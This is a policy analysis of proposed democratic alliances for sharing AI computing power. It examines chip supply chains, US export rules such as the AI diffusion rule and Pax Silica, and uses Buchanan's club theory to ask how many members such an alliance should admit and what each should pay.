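# Terms of membership for a democratic alliance that shares AI computing power

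## What would a democratic compute-sharing alliance be?

A democratic compute-sharing alliance is a proposed arrangement in which democratic states would give one another privileged access to the computing power behind advanced AI, withhold it from adversaries, and accept common safety rules in return. Three American proposals, published between July 2024 and June 2026, describe versions of it. All three rely on American and allied control over advanced chips. The proposals contain much less about what a government would want to know before signing, such as what it would pay and how it could leave.

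Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI systems. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists it as one of three technical inputs to AI, along with data and algorithms. It comes mainly from AI chips, processors built for the very large calculations that AI requires. A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, needs tens of thousands of these chips. Governments have taken an interest in compute because it is easier to control than the other two inputs. Officials can count chips and spot the buildings that house them, and whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published dataset or algorithm.

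### The supply chain and who holds it

Chips designed by the American company Nvidia provide over 60 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest. Almost every leading AI chip is made by one Taiwanese firm, TSMC, whose factories, or fabs, build the circuits on silicon. TSMC needs lithography machines that print the circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes them. Those machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Some analysts think a rival could make advanced chips without them, though much less efficiently, according to Sastry and colleagues. The finished chips go into data centres, which supply the power, cooling and fast networking that let thousands of chips work on one task.

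Few states are supplier states, meaning that their firms or territory control one of these steps. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, places the most sophisticated chipmaking equipment in Japan, the Netherlands and the United States, and the advanced fabs in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. Most other democracies would bring money, land, electricity or skilled people to an alliance, but would have no chokepoint to offer or withhold.

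Even a supplier state may have less control than its place in the supply chain suggests, because neither a firm's headquarters nor its production site gives a government control by itself. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) records the two separately. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine of the recorded positions in the AI supply chain, while operations in Switzerland account for one. Vietnam's own firms hold one position, while its territory hosts four.

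Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that in 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters, China had 14 percent and the European Union had less than 5 percent. Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to hold less computing power than a single site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon runs with the AI company Anthropic. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no major publicly known cluster in operation.

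These shares are estimates, and China's is the least reliable. Federal Reserve staff (2026), using data from the research organisation Epoch AI, treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds because they cover only verified systems and China discloses little. A different method gives a similar result. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an estimate, based on customs records, that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China made itself.

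A machine's location also doesn't determine who owns it or who may use it, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. So when the US government offers to "share" compute, it is mostly offering permission to deal with American firms. To provide machine time itself, the government would have to buy it first or compel the owners to supply it.

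### Private goods, public goods and club goods

Economists classify goods by whether one person's use leaves less for others and whether the owner can keep people out. An AI chip meets both conditions, which makes it a private good. While it runs one customer's calculation it cannot run another's, and its holder can disconnect anyone. A published algorithm is a public good, meaning it meets neither condition, because a million programmers can use it at once and nobody can recall it. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

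A club good lies between the two. Many members can use it together until it becomes crowded, and non-members can be kept out. A data centre that several states own jointly fits this description, within limits. Suppose twelve states share one with 100,000 chips, and each normally keeps 8,000 busy. Together they use 96,000, which leaves 4,000 spare. A thirteenth state with the same needs would raise demand to 104,000, and the data centre would be crowded because some members would have to wait. Crowding sets in early with compute because a chip has a fixed capacity.

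An alliance would deal in public, club and private goods, which give states different reasons to join. Published safety research is a public good, so states can use it without joining. A licence exemption looks like a pure club good, because on paper extending it to one more state takes nothing from existing members. But the chips it covers are private goods, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that demand still exceeds supply. In a shortage, each new member with an exemption competes with the others for the same chips.

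### Four things called sharing

Permission to buy is the simplest kind. A supplier state exempts a member from export licensing, and the member's companies then order chips at the market price and wait their turn. Export controls, which are legal limits on sending goods, software or technical access abroad, keep outsiders away. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips had been smuggled in by the end of 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China.

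A seller cannot easily take back chips it has delivered, but it can refuse the next order. That refusal soon hurts the buyer, because hardware dates quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If that continues, the computing power of a stock of chips bought today will be less than a sixth as large in two years, relative to the industry's quarterly sales.

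A customer who rents computing power instead sends calculations over a network to chips that stay in someone else's building. Most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Once a provider knows who a customer is, it can easily exclude them by closing the account or, as a last resort, unplugging the machine. Providers can cut off alliance members in the same way. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that a state whose armed forces depend on foreign providers might find its access throttled or cut in a crisis.

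States or their companies can also own a facility jointly. France and the United Arab Emirates are pursuing a data-centre venture worth more than $30 billion, backed by the Emirati investment fund MGX. Partners in such a project can bar outsiders by contract, but whoever runs the site still controls its network and power, and the host government can give that operator orders. A partner abroad therefore depends on others to keep its share of the machines running.

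Finally, a member may want only the finished model. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers and answers queries from abroad, it can refuse outsiders as easily as a cloud provider can. If the member instead receives the model's weights, the numbers set during training, then excluding outsiders depends on preventing theft and leaks everywhere the weights are held. Anyone with a copy can make more, and running a copy takes far less compute than training did. The supplier still keeps some leverage over the recipient, because a model that gets no updates soon falls behind.

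### Three designs

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) is an early statement of the idea. Its title recalls "Atoms for Peace", Eisenhower's 1953 speech on the promise and danger of nuclear technology. O'Keefe, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI who had earlier worked at OpenAI, proposed that members regulate frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes, share its benefits widely, and stop non-members from undermining either commitment. The shared benefits are meant to compensate states for the burden of regulation, and denying chips to non-members is meant to keep the agreement from collapsing.

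This plan mostly offers benefits other than chips. O'Keefe lists subsidised access to frontier models, help in adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity for running them, training and cash, and wants the recipient states to say which they would value. The countries that gain most from AI would have to contribute. In return for the benefits, each member would apply common safety standards to any frontier system built or used on its territory, and monitor large compute providers to enforce them. A central organisation would issue the standards and national governments would write them into law. Inspectors and fellow members would check compliance, as happens at the International Atomic Energy Agency, and a state that broke the rules would risk expulsion.

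The United States and its democratic allies in Asia and Europe would form the core of the alliance, and most states that accept the package could join. O'Keefe deliberately leaves open whether members must be democracies, because if China built an independent chip industry, the alliance would be much weaker without China.

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposes a more confrontational alliance, whose members would freely share chips and chipmaking equipment and jointly deny both to adversaries. Members would also coordinate their rules on dangerous AI, spread AI's economic benefits among themselves, defend each other with AI-based weapons, cyberdefences and intelligence, refuse to use AI for repression, and cooperate against job losses. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers and so has a commercial interest in some of what the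 essay recommends.

The demands go well beyond chip security. At home, Amodei wants outside testers to examine the most powerful models for four dangers, and he wants governments to have the power to block a release. The dangers are cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that would speed up the other three. The coalition would extend these policies abroad, along with safeguards against surveillance and the domestic use of autonomous weapons. It would start with like-minded democracies and then admit less natural partners that were ready to meet its standards, and Amodei hopes it would eventually include the whole world. He also promises that each nation would keep full authority over its own affairs. It is hard to see how the coalition could hold members to its standards and keep that promise without an agreed way to decide whether a member has met them,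 and Amodei names no body to do this.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose a much less structured coalition, a "loose network" with no formal organisation. They argue that the United States will run short of power, sites and public patience, so it needs partners that can build data centres too. Their proposed partners include Australia, Canada, the EU states, India, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The coalition would work with the Gulf monarchies but avoid relying on them. Some middle powers might prefer a grouping without the United States, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues reject this because they regard American technology and capital as indispensable.

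Members would get preferential treatment under chip export rules, faster screening of each other's investments, and joint work on safety research and critical minerals. They would be expected to keep shared standards, such as those for data-centre security, testing and incident reporting. The export rules would be modelled on the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule, which sorted countries into tiers of access partly by their security ties to the United States, though the proposal favours negotiating a successor with allies over imposing one. The alliance would grow issue by issue, through bilateral deals and small groups. The proposal describes the Trump administration's Pax Silica supply-chain initiative as a good first step.

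| | O'Keefe | Amodei | Phillips-Robins and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | US and democratic allies at the core; most willing states may join | Aligned democracies first | US, its democratic allies and India; Gulf states as outside partners |
| What is shared | Model access, computing capacity, training, cash | Chips, chipmaking equipment, defence, economic benefits | Preferential chip exports, investment, research |
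| What is demanded | Safety regulation; denial of high-risk AI to non-members | Denial to adversaries; safety rules; no AI-powered repression | Common standards on security, testing and incidents |
| Growth | Open to states that accept the package | Outward to states that meet the standards | Issue by issue |
| Entry test | Partly open: democracies-only rule undecided | Partly open: standards sketched, no judge named | Open |
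| Dues | Partly open: main beneficiaries contribute; no formula or budget | Open | Open |
| Votes | Open | Open | Open |
| Exit rules | Partly open: expulsion, but no terms for leaving | Open | Open |

Some of these gaps are deliberate in proposals for a loose network. A group that makes no binding decisions does not need a voting rule, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues say governments should be wary of locking themselves in while the right policies remain unclear. The gaps are harder to justify in Amodei's plan, because members would have to defend each other and accept limits on how they police their own citizens. O'Keefe wants procedures to restrain the most powerful members but does not say what they would be.

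Expulsion, the only penalty that any of the three spells out, would hurt some members much more than others. A state that rents capacity or queries a model on a foreign server could lose access the same day, while one that has bought chips would keep them and lose only the replacements. O'Keefe recognized that a member might take its share of chips and model weights and then defect, and concluded that benefits must be useful to the recipient yet safe against betrayal. Renting comes closest to being safe against betrayal, but it is also what a government worried about being cut off has most reason to refuse.

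## How far do existing agreements already go?

An alliance that trades access to computing power for good conduct needs a benefit it can withhold from outsiders, a condition for entry, a check on compliance and a penalty for breaking the rules. The United States has already tried several of these, some by agreement with other states and some by regulation alone. Its AI diffusion rule of January 2025 had some version of all four, but the United States wrote the rule alone and abandoned it two days before companies had to comply. Pax Silica, a declaration with 25 signatories by August 2026, has almost none of the four.

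### The AI diffusion rule

A week before the Biden administration left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion (BIS, 2025). The rule required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, then waived or eased the requirement depending on where the buyer was.

Under the US rule on AI chip exports, buyers in 18 favoured places faced almost no limits. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), a law firm's guide to the rule, lists ten EU members (Belgium, the Netherlands, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Finland) and eight others (the United Kingdom, Norway, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan). Countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran, remained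 shut out. Almost every other country, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore and Switzerland, had its imports capped. The rule divided the EU's single market because the other 17 members were not on the favoured list.

A company's status depended on where its ultimate parent had its headquarters, as well as on its own location. The Berlin subsidiary of an Indian firm would not have counted as German, because India was not one of the favoured places.

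Each middle-group country could import the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100s from 2025 to 2027. BIS set this cap in total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing power, so a country that bought faster chips would have reached its limit with fewer of them. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out how governments and companies could qualify for higher limits.

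| Route | Who could use it | Allowance in a middle-group country | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders | Any company | About 1,700 chips per company a year, outside the national cap | None |
| National cap | Companies without trusted status | 50,000 chips for the whole country | A licence |
| Government agreement | The national government | Cap rises to 100,000 | Alignment with US policy on export controls, clean energy and technology security |
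| National trusted status | A company from any country not under embargo | Up to 320,000 chips over two years, outside the cap | Security standards, audits and reports |
| Universal trusted status | A company from the United States or a favoured place | Up to 7 percent of the company's own AI computing power, outside the cap | The same standards; at most 25 percent outside the favoured places |

Under the standard cap, buyers in Poland, for example, could have imported a total of 50,000 chips. An agreement between the Polish government and Washington would have raised that to 100,000. Trusted companies had allocations separate from the country's, as BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains. One Polish company with national trusted status could therefore have added 320,000 chips, and an American cloud provider with a million chips worldwide could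 have added 70,000 by using its full 7 percent, bringing the total to 490,000. The government's own promises would account for only 50,000 of the extra chips, and the certification of companies for the other 390,000. An alliance that wants states to change their laws would probably need to reward governments more generously.

The conditions for national trusted status fill more than two pages of the Federal Register, the US government's official gazette, and cover a data centre's ownership, physical security, suppliers, staff and permitted uses. The data centre's systems had to meet FedRAMP High, the strictest US government standard for cloud services that hold unclassified data. The operator had to keep records, undergo audits and report to BIS, and could not rent computing power to customers from embargoed countries.

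Even a certified company could not build a cluster large enough to train the most advanced models. According to Gibson Dunn, BIS set the national allowances about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected those models to need. American companies with universal status also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. Under the rule, middle-group countries would have gained many chips for running AI and for training models somewhat behind the best, but they would have had no prospect of catching up.

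All of these conditions were meant to prevent theft, smuggling and use by adversaries. The rule restricted exports of model weights trained with 10^26 operations or more, unless the developer had published them. But it didn't require governments to test frontier models or report AI incidents, which alliance members would be expected to do under the proposals.

BIS's main penalty was to refuse a licence, and officials would have presumed refusal for exports above the national cap. A company that broke the rule would also have faced the ordinary legal penalties for export violations. Catching violations abroad would have been harder. BIS claimed authority over closed models trained anywhere in the world on controlled chips, but Gibson Dunn doubted that all foreign developers would learn of this claim or submit to it. The small-order route had a more obvious weakness. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy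 (2025) pointed out in *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* that a buyer could set up several shell companies. Thirty of them could have imported 51,000 chips in a year without applying for a licence, which is more than the country's entire three-year cap.

The entry condition was vaguer still. BIS said it had chosen the 18 because their governments had measures against diversion and their firms would use AI in the common security interest. A government in the middle group could infer that it needed tighter export controls, but as Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy noted, the rule did not mention promotion. They wanted Washington to say that promotion was negotiable but, to preserve leverage, not to disclose exactly what it would require. That would suit the United States better than its partners, because a government can get an unpopular reform through parliament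 more easily if it knows what it will get in return.

### Withdrawal and replacement

On 13 May 2025 the Trump administration told officials not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argues that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies with paperwork and damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status".

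The diplomatic complaint had substance. India and Israel had objected to their exclusion from the favoured group, according to Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) supported the rule's security aims but reported substantial concern among partners about its complexity. The rule would have let most middle-group countries buy all the chips they were likely to need, yet some close partners took their place in the ranking as an insult. An alliance that ranks its members could cause similar offence.

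BIS promised a replacement and took 18 months to produce one, although CNAS had warned that even short pauses could encourage stockpiling and smuggling. In the meantime, BIS issued guidance, confirming on 31 May 2026 that subsidiaries of Chinese companies need a licence for advanced chips wherever they are located. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that Chinese firms may by then have been buying Nvidia's Blackwell chips through such subsidiaries without licences, though administration officials disputed whether the gap had ever existed.

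The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) presented it as a measure against remote access, in which customers who cannot import American chips rent them in third countries. According to a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that chips will go to a data centre supplying more than 12 million TPP to companies from China or other embargoed countries. That is about 760 H100s at the diffusion rule's conversion rate. Linked data centres count together, and the control still applies if the owner changes the chips' use after buying them.

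The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick found a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion there (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy predicted in 2025 that controls on some countries would push smugglers into others, perhaps in Latin America, and Brazil's inclusion fits that prediction. Qualifying buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. An American cloud provider in Singapore can therefore import chips without a licence, while a Singaporean competitor has to apply for one.

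This replacement formally rescinds most of the diffusion rule, including its control on model weights. It closes a gap that China had exploited, but the changes Morrison Foerster lists include no new way for a government to earn better access. The diffusion rule had offered middle-group governments something in return for cooperation.

### Pax Silica

Singapore had reason to expect better treatment, because eleven months earlier it had been a founding signatory of Pax Silica, the Trump administration's supply-chain initiative. After the November rule, its government defended the country as a trusted business hub (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, was soon seeking "trusted access" for legitimate businesses (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*).

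In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, the signatories promise to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of technologies behind the AI economy. This is the firmest offer in the text of about 500 words, and it commits governments only to try. The declaration does not define a trusted partner or specify who decides which partners qualify. Elsewhere, the signatories "recognize", "believe", "encourage" and "intend". They "understand the importance" of cooperating to enforce their respective policies on sensitive technology, but they do not agree to adopt the same policies.

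The declaration creates no dues, votes, inspections or secretariat. It has no procedure for expelling a member or for leaving, though a government would hardly need one to leave because signing creates no obligations. Washington could presumably stop inviting a signatory to meetings or leave it out of projects. *Pax Silica*, an analysis by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, calls the declaration a non-binding statement of intent that neither creates nor dismantles any instruments.

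Such light terms made it easy to join. Seven countries signed in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel, according to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution*, a timeline from ITIF, an American technology-policy think tank. By August 2026 there were 25 signatories. The European Commission signed for the EU on 25 June and, in *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), described the signature as helping Europe's own technological sovereignty.

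Pax Silica's membership matches neither the set of democracies nor the diffusion rule's top group of favoured allies. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates belong, but Canada, which was in that top group, does not. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* reports criticism of Canada's absence. Taiwan endorsed the principles through a separate arrangement.

Signatories have received some practical benefits. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who runs the initiative, announced a "Pax Pass" that would speed AI-related cargo from partner countries through Panama with pre-approved processing, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*. Israel is to host a semiconductor plant called Fort Foundry One. Organisers can deny faster shipping to outsiders, but that benefit is small compared with the chips themselves.

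Pax Silica does not reserve chips for its signatories. In December 2025, the month of the first signatures, the United States approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to selected Chinese customers. Kyiv Post's *State Dept. Defends China Chip Exports, Unveils Pax Silica Supply-Chain Initiative* reports that Helberg defended such sales when presenting the initiative. Some commentators have still called Pax Silica a "club" whose insiders could enforce chokepoints in the supply chain, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted in an analysis of India's position. The Elcano Royal Institute expects that in a crisis allies would get chips before customers who are not allies. That priority would be valuable, but the declaration does not promise it, and Singapore's experience gives little reason to count on it.

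Ryan Fedasiuk, a former State Department adviser, makes a more favourable case in the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026). Fedasiuk argues that the coalition can hold together without formal penalties because countries that build their data centres on American chips, cloud platforms and models will find it expensive to switch. Switching costs may well keep a country buying American technology, but they do not make it keep any particular promise, and they apply equally to a non-member that has bought the same equipment. Fedasiuk also warns that partners will turn against Washington if it treats them as vassals.

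### The AI Opportunity Statement

The June summit produced a second document, the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, which 35 countries signed. The signatories commit to favoring pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Helberg said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction".

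The statement associates partnership with regulating less, which is close to the opposite of a safety condition. O'Keefe and Amodei want access to depend on a state's willingness to regulate the most dangerous systems. A later alliance that required model testing would ask many of these governments to reverse a position they recently endorsed.

The reversal might not be difficult for them, because a broad preference for growth does not rule out any particular safety law. The American position is also more flexible than Helberg's slogan suggests. At the same summit, Helberg defended a "very careful, deliberate approach" to releasing the most advanced models, arguing that partners might otherwise suffer cyberattacks. Shared rules against theft and cyberattack would therefore be easier to add to Pax Silica than general limits on AI development.

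### Export packages and Gulf deals

President Trump ordered the American AI Exports Program in July 2025. Groups of firms propose packages that combine chips, data centres, models and applications for foreign customers, and the US government helps finance and promote the packages it selects. The US government can easily withhold that support. But the applicants are firms, so a foreign government can benefit without joining anything or accepting common rules.

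Even supporters of the export programme want firmer conditions. The America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, calls in its brief *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* for rigorous and consistent security rules so that exports do not help adversaries. The administration did not at first connect the programme to Pax Silica. The Commerce Department's March 2026 guidance did not mention the initiative, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed*. Giving signatories priority for financing would turn an existing subsidy into a reason to join Pax Silica.

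The Gulf states have negotiated for chips individually. The Biden administration spent months helping to broker a deal between Microsoft and the Emirati AI company G42, but failed to reach a wider agreement with the UAE's government. The Trump administration reached one, the US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership, in May 2025. According to the White House, the UAE agreed to bring its national-security regulations closer to American ones, with strong protections against the diversion of American technology, and to finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE.

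In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved exports of the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips to G42, provided the company met security and reporting requirements. Neither announcement described its conditions in nearly as much detail as the diffusion rule did. Outsiders cannot tell from them what the UAE would have to do to lose its access, or what another government should offer.

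Bilateral deals let Washington ask each country for what it is best placed to give. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy wanted Washington to demand that the Gulf states stop investing in China's AI and chip industries, which would make little sense to ask of Norway. But they doubted that the State and Commerce departments could negotiate and supervise dozens of such deals. They expected either a backlog of licences or deals that gave the technology away for trade concessions of little value.

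### The arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Benefit outsiders can be denied | Entry condition | Check on compliance | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI diffusion rule (never enforced) | Large chip imports | Security standards for companies; policy alignment for a higher national cap; no stated route to the top group | Audits and reports by companies | Refusal of licences; export-law penalties |
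| November 2026 rule | Chip exports under licence | Buyer's country and customers | Exporters' knowledge and checks on customers | Refusal of licences; export-law penalties |
| *Pax Silica Declaration* | Little beyond faster shipping and joint projects | Signature | None | None |
| AI Opportunity Statement | None stated | Support for growth over strict regulation | None stated | None stated |
| American AI Exports Program | Government finance and promotion | Selection of a company's package | Ordinary export controls | Ordinary export controls |
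| US–UAE partnership | Chip exports under licence | Closer security rules; investment in the United States | Company reporting | Refusal of further licences |

Every real check or penalty in the table rests on American export law. That law lets the United States enforce the terms against a foreign buyer and also rewrite them without the buyer's consent. Middle-group governments that began preparing for the diffusion rule in January 2025 had nothing to qualify for by mid-May. In *Forget tariffs. New US chip rules are the bigger concern*, Chen (2026) sees Washington as increasingly willing to act alone on advanced chips, even when this hurts its partners.

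The *Pax Silica Declaration* gives those partners no protection against such changes. It did not oblige the United States to consult Singapore before imposing the licence requirement, or anyone before cutting off foreign access to Anthropic's newest Claude models in June 2026. A compute-sharing alliance would have to add duties for the supplier, such as a notice period before new restrictions or a guarantee for orders members have already placed.

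## How many members should a club admit, and what should each pay?

Each state that joins a compute-sharing alliance competes with the others for scarce chips, but it can also help pay for whatever the alliance builds. The economist James Buchanan showed how to balance these two effects in a 1965 article, "An Economic Theory of Clubs". The Fraser Institute's *Clubs and Externalities* (2023) explains the theory with a swimming pool. People who share a pool must decide its size and the number of members together, because the size limits how many people can use the pool, and the number of members affects how large a pool they can afford.

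### Buchanan's model

Suppose n identical states share a facility of capacity K and split its cost, C(K), equally. Each gets a benefit b(K,n), which rises with capacity and, once the facility is busy, falls as membership grows. Each state's net benefit is then:

b(K,n) − C(K)/n

To find the best number of members, hold the facility fixed and admit one more state. Everyone's share of the cost drops from C/n to C/(n+1), a saving of roughly C/n². Everyone also loses something to crowding. Admitting states pays until the saving has shrunk to the size of the loss:

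C(K)/n² = −∂b/∂n

The right-hand side is the benefit each member loses when one more state joins.

To find the best capacity, hold membership fixed and add one unit. Each member's benefit rises by ∂b/∂K and its bill rises by C′(K)/n, where C′(K) is the cost of the extra unit. The members should stop building when the two are equal. Multiplying both by n gives:

n × ∂b/∂K = C′(K)

All the members benefit from an extra unit of shared computing power, so the club should compare their combined gain with the unit's cost. A state that counted only its own gain would build too little.

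A hypothetical facility costs 100, in any currency. Each added member lowers every member's benefit by 1 in the first case and by 4 in the second.

| Members | Share of cost | Crowding loss at 1 per member | Total burden | Crowding loss at 4 per member | Total burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 | 4 | 29 | 16 | 41 |
| 5 | 20 | 5 | 25 | 20 | **40** |
| 8 | 12.5 | 8 | 20.5 | 32 | 44.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | **20** | 40 | 50 |
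| 12 | 8.3 | 12 | 20.3 | 48 | 56.3 |
| 20 | 5 | 20 | 25 | 80 | 85 |

The best size is ten members in the first case and five in the second. With a constant crowding cost, the best size is the square root of the ratio of the facility's cost to the crowding cost, so the crowding cost must quadruple to halve the best size. A club slightly over or under its best size loses little. With the milder crowding, members of a club of twelve are almost as well off as members of a club of ten.

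The example assumes that the facility cannot grow, but a compute club could buy more chips. Suppose capacity costs 1 per unit and crowding depends only on the number of members per unit. Ten states sharing 100 units would each pay 10 and lose 10 to crowding. Twenty states sharing 200 units would each pay and lose the same amounts. In this case, the model determines the number of chips per member but not the number of members.

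The number of members matters when the chips needed or available do not grow in proportion to it. A small club may be unable to afford enough chips for a frontier training run, which favours a larger club. A chip shortage favours a smaller one, because the members cannot buy more chips to meet a newcomer's demand. Since demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, an alliance formed today should worry more about crowding than one formed during a glut.

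The club should also consider what a newcomer brings. Where electricity is the bottleneck, a state that can connect data centres quickly may relieve more crowding than it causes. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a 100-megawatt American data centre and found that a year's delay would cost about $550 million over the centre's life, more than if electricity prices doubled. They estimate that a project takes about 22 months to go from approval to running chips in the United Arab Emirates and 24 months in the United States. Germany was the slowest of the ten countries they compared.

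Crowding includes more than queues for chips. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, considers an American-led project in which allies and companies would develop frontier AI together. Allies could share the cost and spread the debt across several governments. Belfield weighs these advantages against the difficulty of making joint decisions, disputes over access and benefits, and security risks. All three problems are likely to grow with membership, so they should count as crowding even when there are plenty of chips.

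### Small circles and wide ones

An alliance would offer several benefits, each with a different best number of members. Buchanan's later chapter *Which Goods Should Be Public* classifies goods by how divisible they are. Members have to divide chip-hours among themselves, but every member can use the whole of a safety study.

Policy writers often omit crowding from the definition of a club good. NYU DRI's *A Framework for Trusted Openness in the Digital Age* does so in proposing a club of democracies whose digital systems would work together. Economists who study clubs usually include crowding, as Fraser and Hollander do in *On Membership in Clubs*. The difference affects how many members to admit. Without crowding, the saving C/n² is positive at every size, so members should admit anyone willing to pay. A club that wanted to turn states away would need another reason, such as security or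 bargaining power.

An alliance that shares chip-hours should stay small, or grow only as fast as its supply of chips. The same applies if members share queries to a model on the alliance's servers, because every answer uses some chip time.

Model weights are harder to classify. Copying them leaves no less for anyone else, which suggests admitting many members, but each new holder adds to the risk of theft. Suppose each holder has a 2 percent chance of a leak each year, independent of the others. The chance of at least one leak in a given year is 18 percent with ten holders and 40 percent with 25. A leak would harm every member, so this risk limits how many members the club should admit, much as crowding does.

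Safety research and test methods should usually be shared most widely. A government that tests its models properly also protects its neighbours, so existing members gain when outsiders adopt the same methods. Each additional state that files incident reports also gives the others more to learn from. But some test questions have to stay secret, because developers who know them can train a model to pass. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues also point out in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that some safety research helps people build more capable systems. An alliance could limit those questions and that research to members it trusts with the models themselves, and publish the rest.

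Buchanan's theory supports this kind of layering. The Fraser Institute uses it to explain why local governments often run elementary schools while states or nations run universities, which serve a larger group efficiently. The EU already organises computing power in layers. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body, coordinates national centres within a shared European structure and has offered capacity for AI training since a 2024 amendment.

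Layers would reduce waste, but they would also weaken the alliance's bargaining position. If safety research is free to all, the alliance cannot use it to reward states for keeping their promises, so chips, models and money have to provide the whole incentive to accept safety obligations. States in the outer circle may also resent their place, as India and Israel resented theirs under the diffusion rule. I would still publish most safety research, because withholding it would make the members less safe.

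### Founders, newcomers and a dominant supplier

Buchanan assumed identical members to keep the model simple. Later economists dropped that assumption, and *Club theory* (Sandler and Tschirhart, 1997) surveys work on unequal members, uncertain use and hidden information. Inequality matters here because founders, newcomers and suppliers would each prefer a different size of alliance.

Suppose the benefit to each member of the facility that costs 100 is 40 minus the number of members. With ten members, each gets 30, pays 10 and keeps 20. With twenty, each gets 20, pays 5 and keeps 15. The founders therefore want to stop at ten, even though expanding to twenty would raise the combined gain from 200 to 300.

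An entry fee could resolve this conflict. If ten newcomers each paid 5 to the founders, each founder would still have 20, and each newcomer would have 10 left. Any fee between 5 and 15 would leave both groups better off than if the club had stayed closed. Instead of cash, a newcomer could contribute electricity, data-centre sites or a change in its export laws, provided the founders valued it enough.

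The result changes if one state owns the facility and sets the terms. Suppose the owner doesn't use the facility itself and charges each member the most that member would pay, so members gain nothing from joining. With ten members, the owner collects 300 and keeps 200 after costs. With twenty, it collects 400 and keeps 300, the most it can make. It therefore admits twice as many states as an equal club would.

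In practice the United States is also the largest user of AI chips. If each admission deprived US firms of capacity worth a further 10, the best number of members for the United States would fall from 20 to 15. Its choice of members would also depend on aims besides money, such as support against China. An alliance run by its main supplier could therefore be larger or smaller than the other members would like, and could include different states from the ones they would choose.

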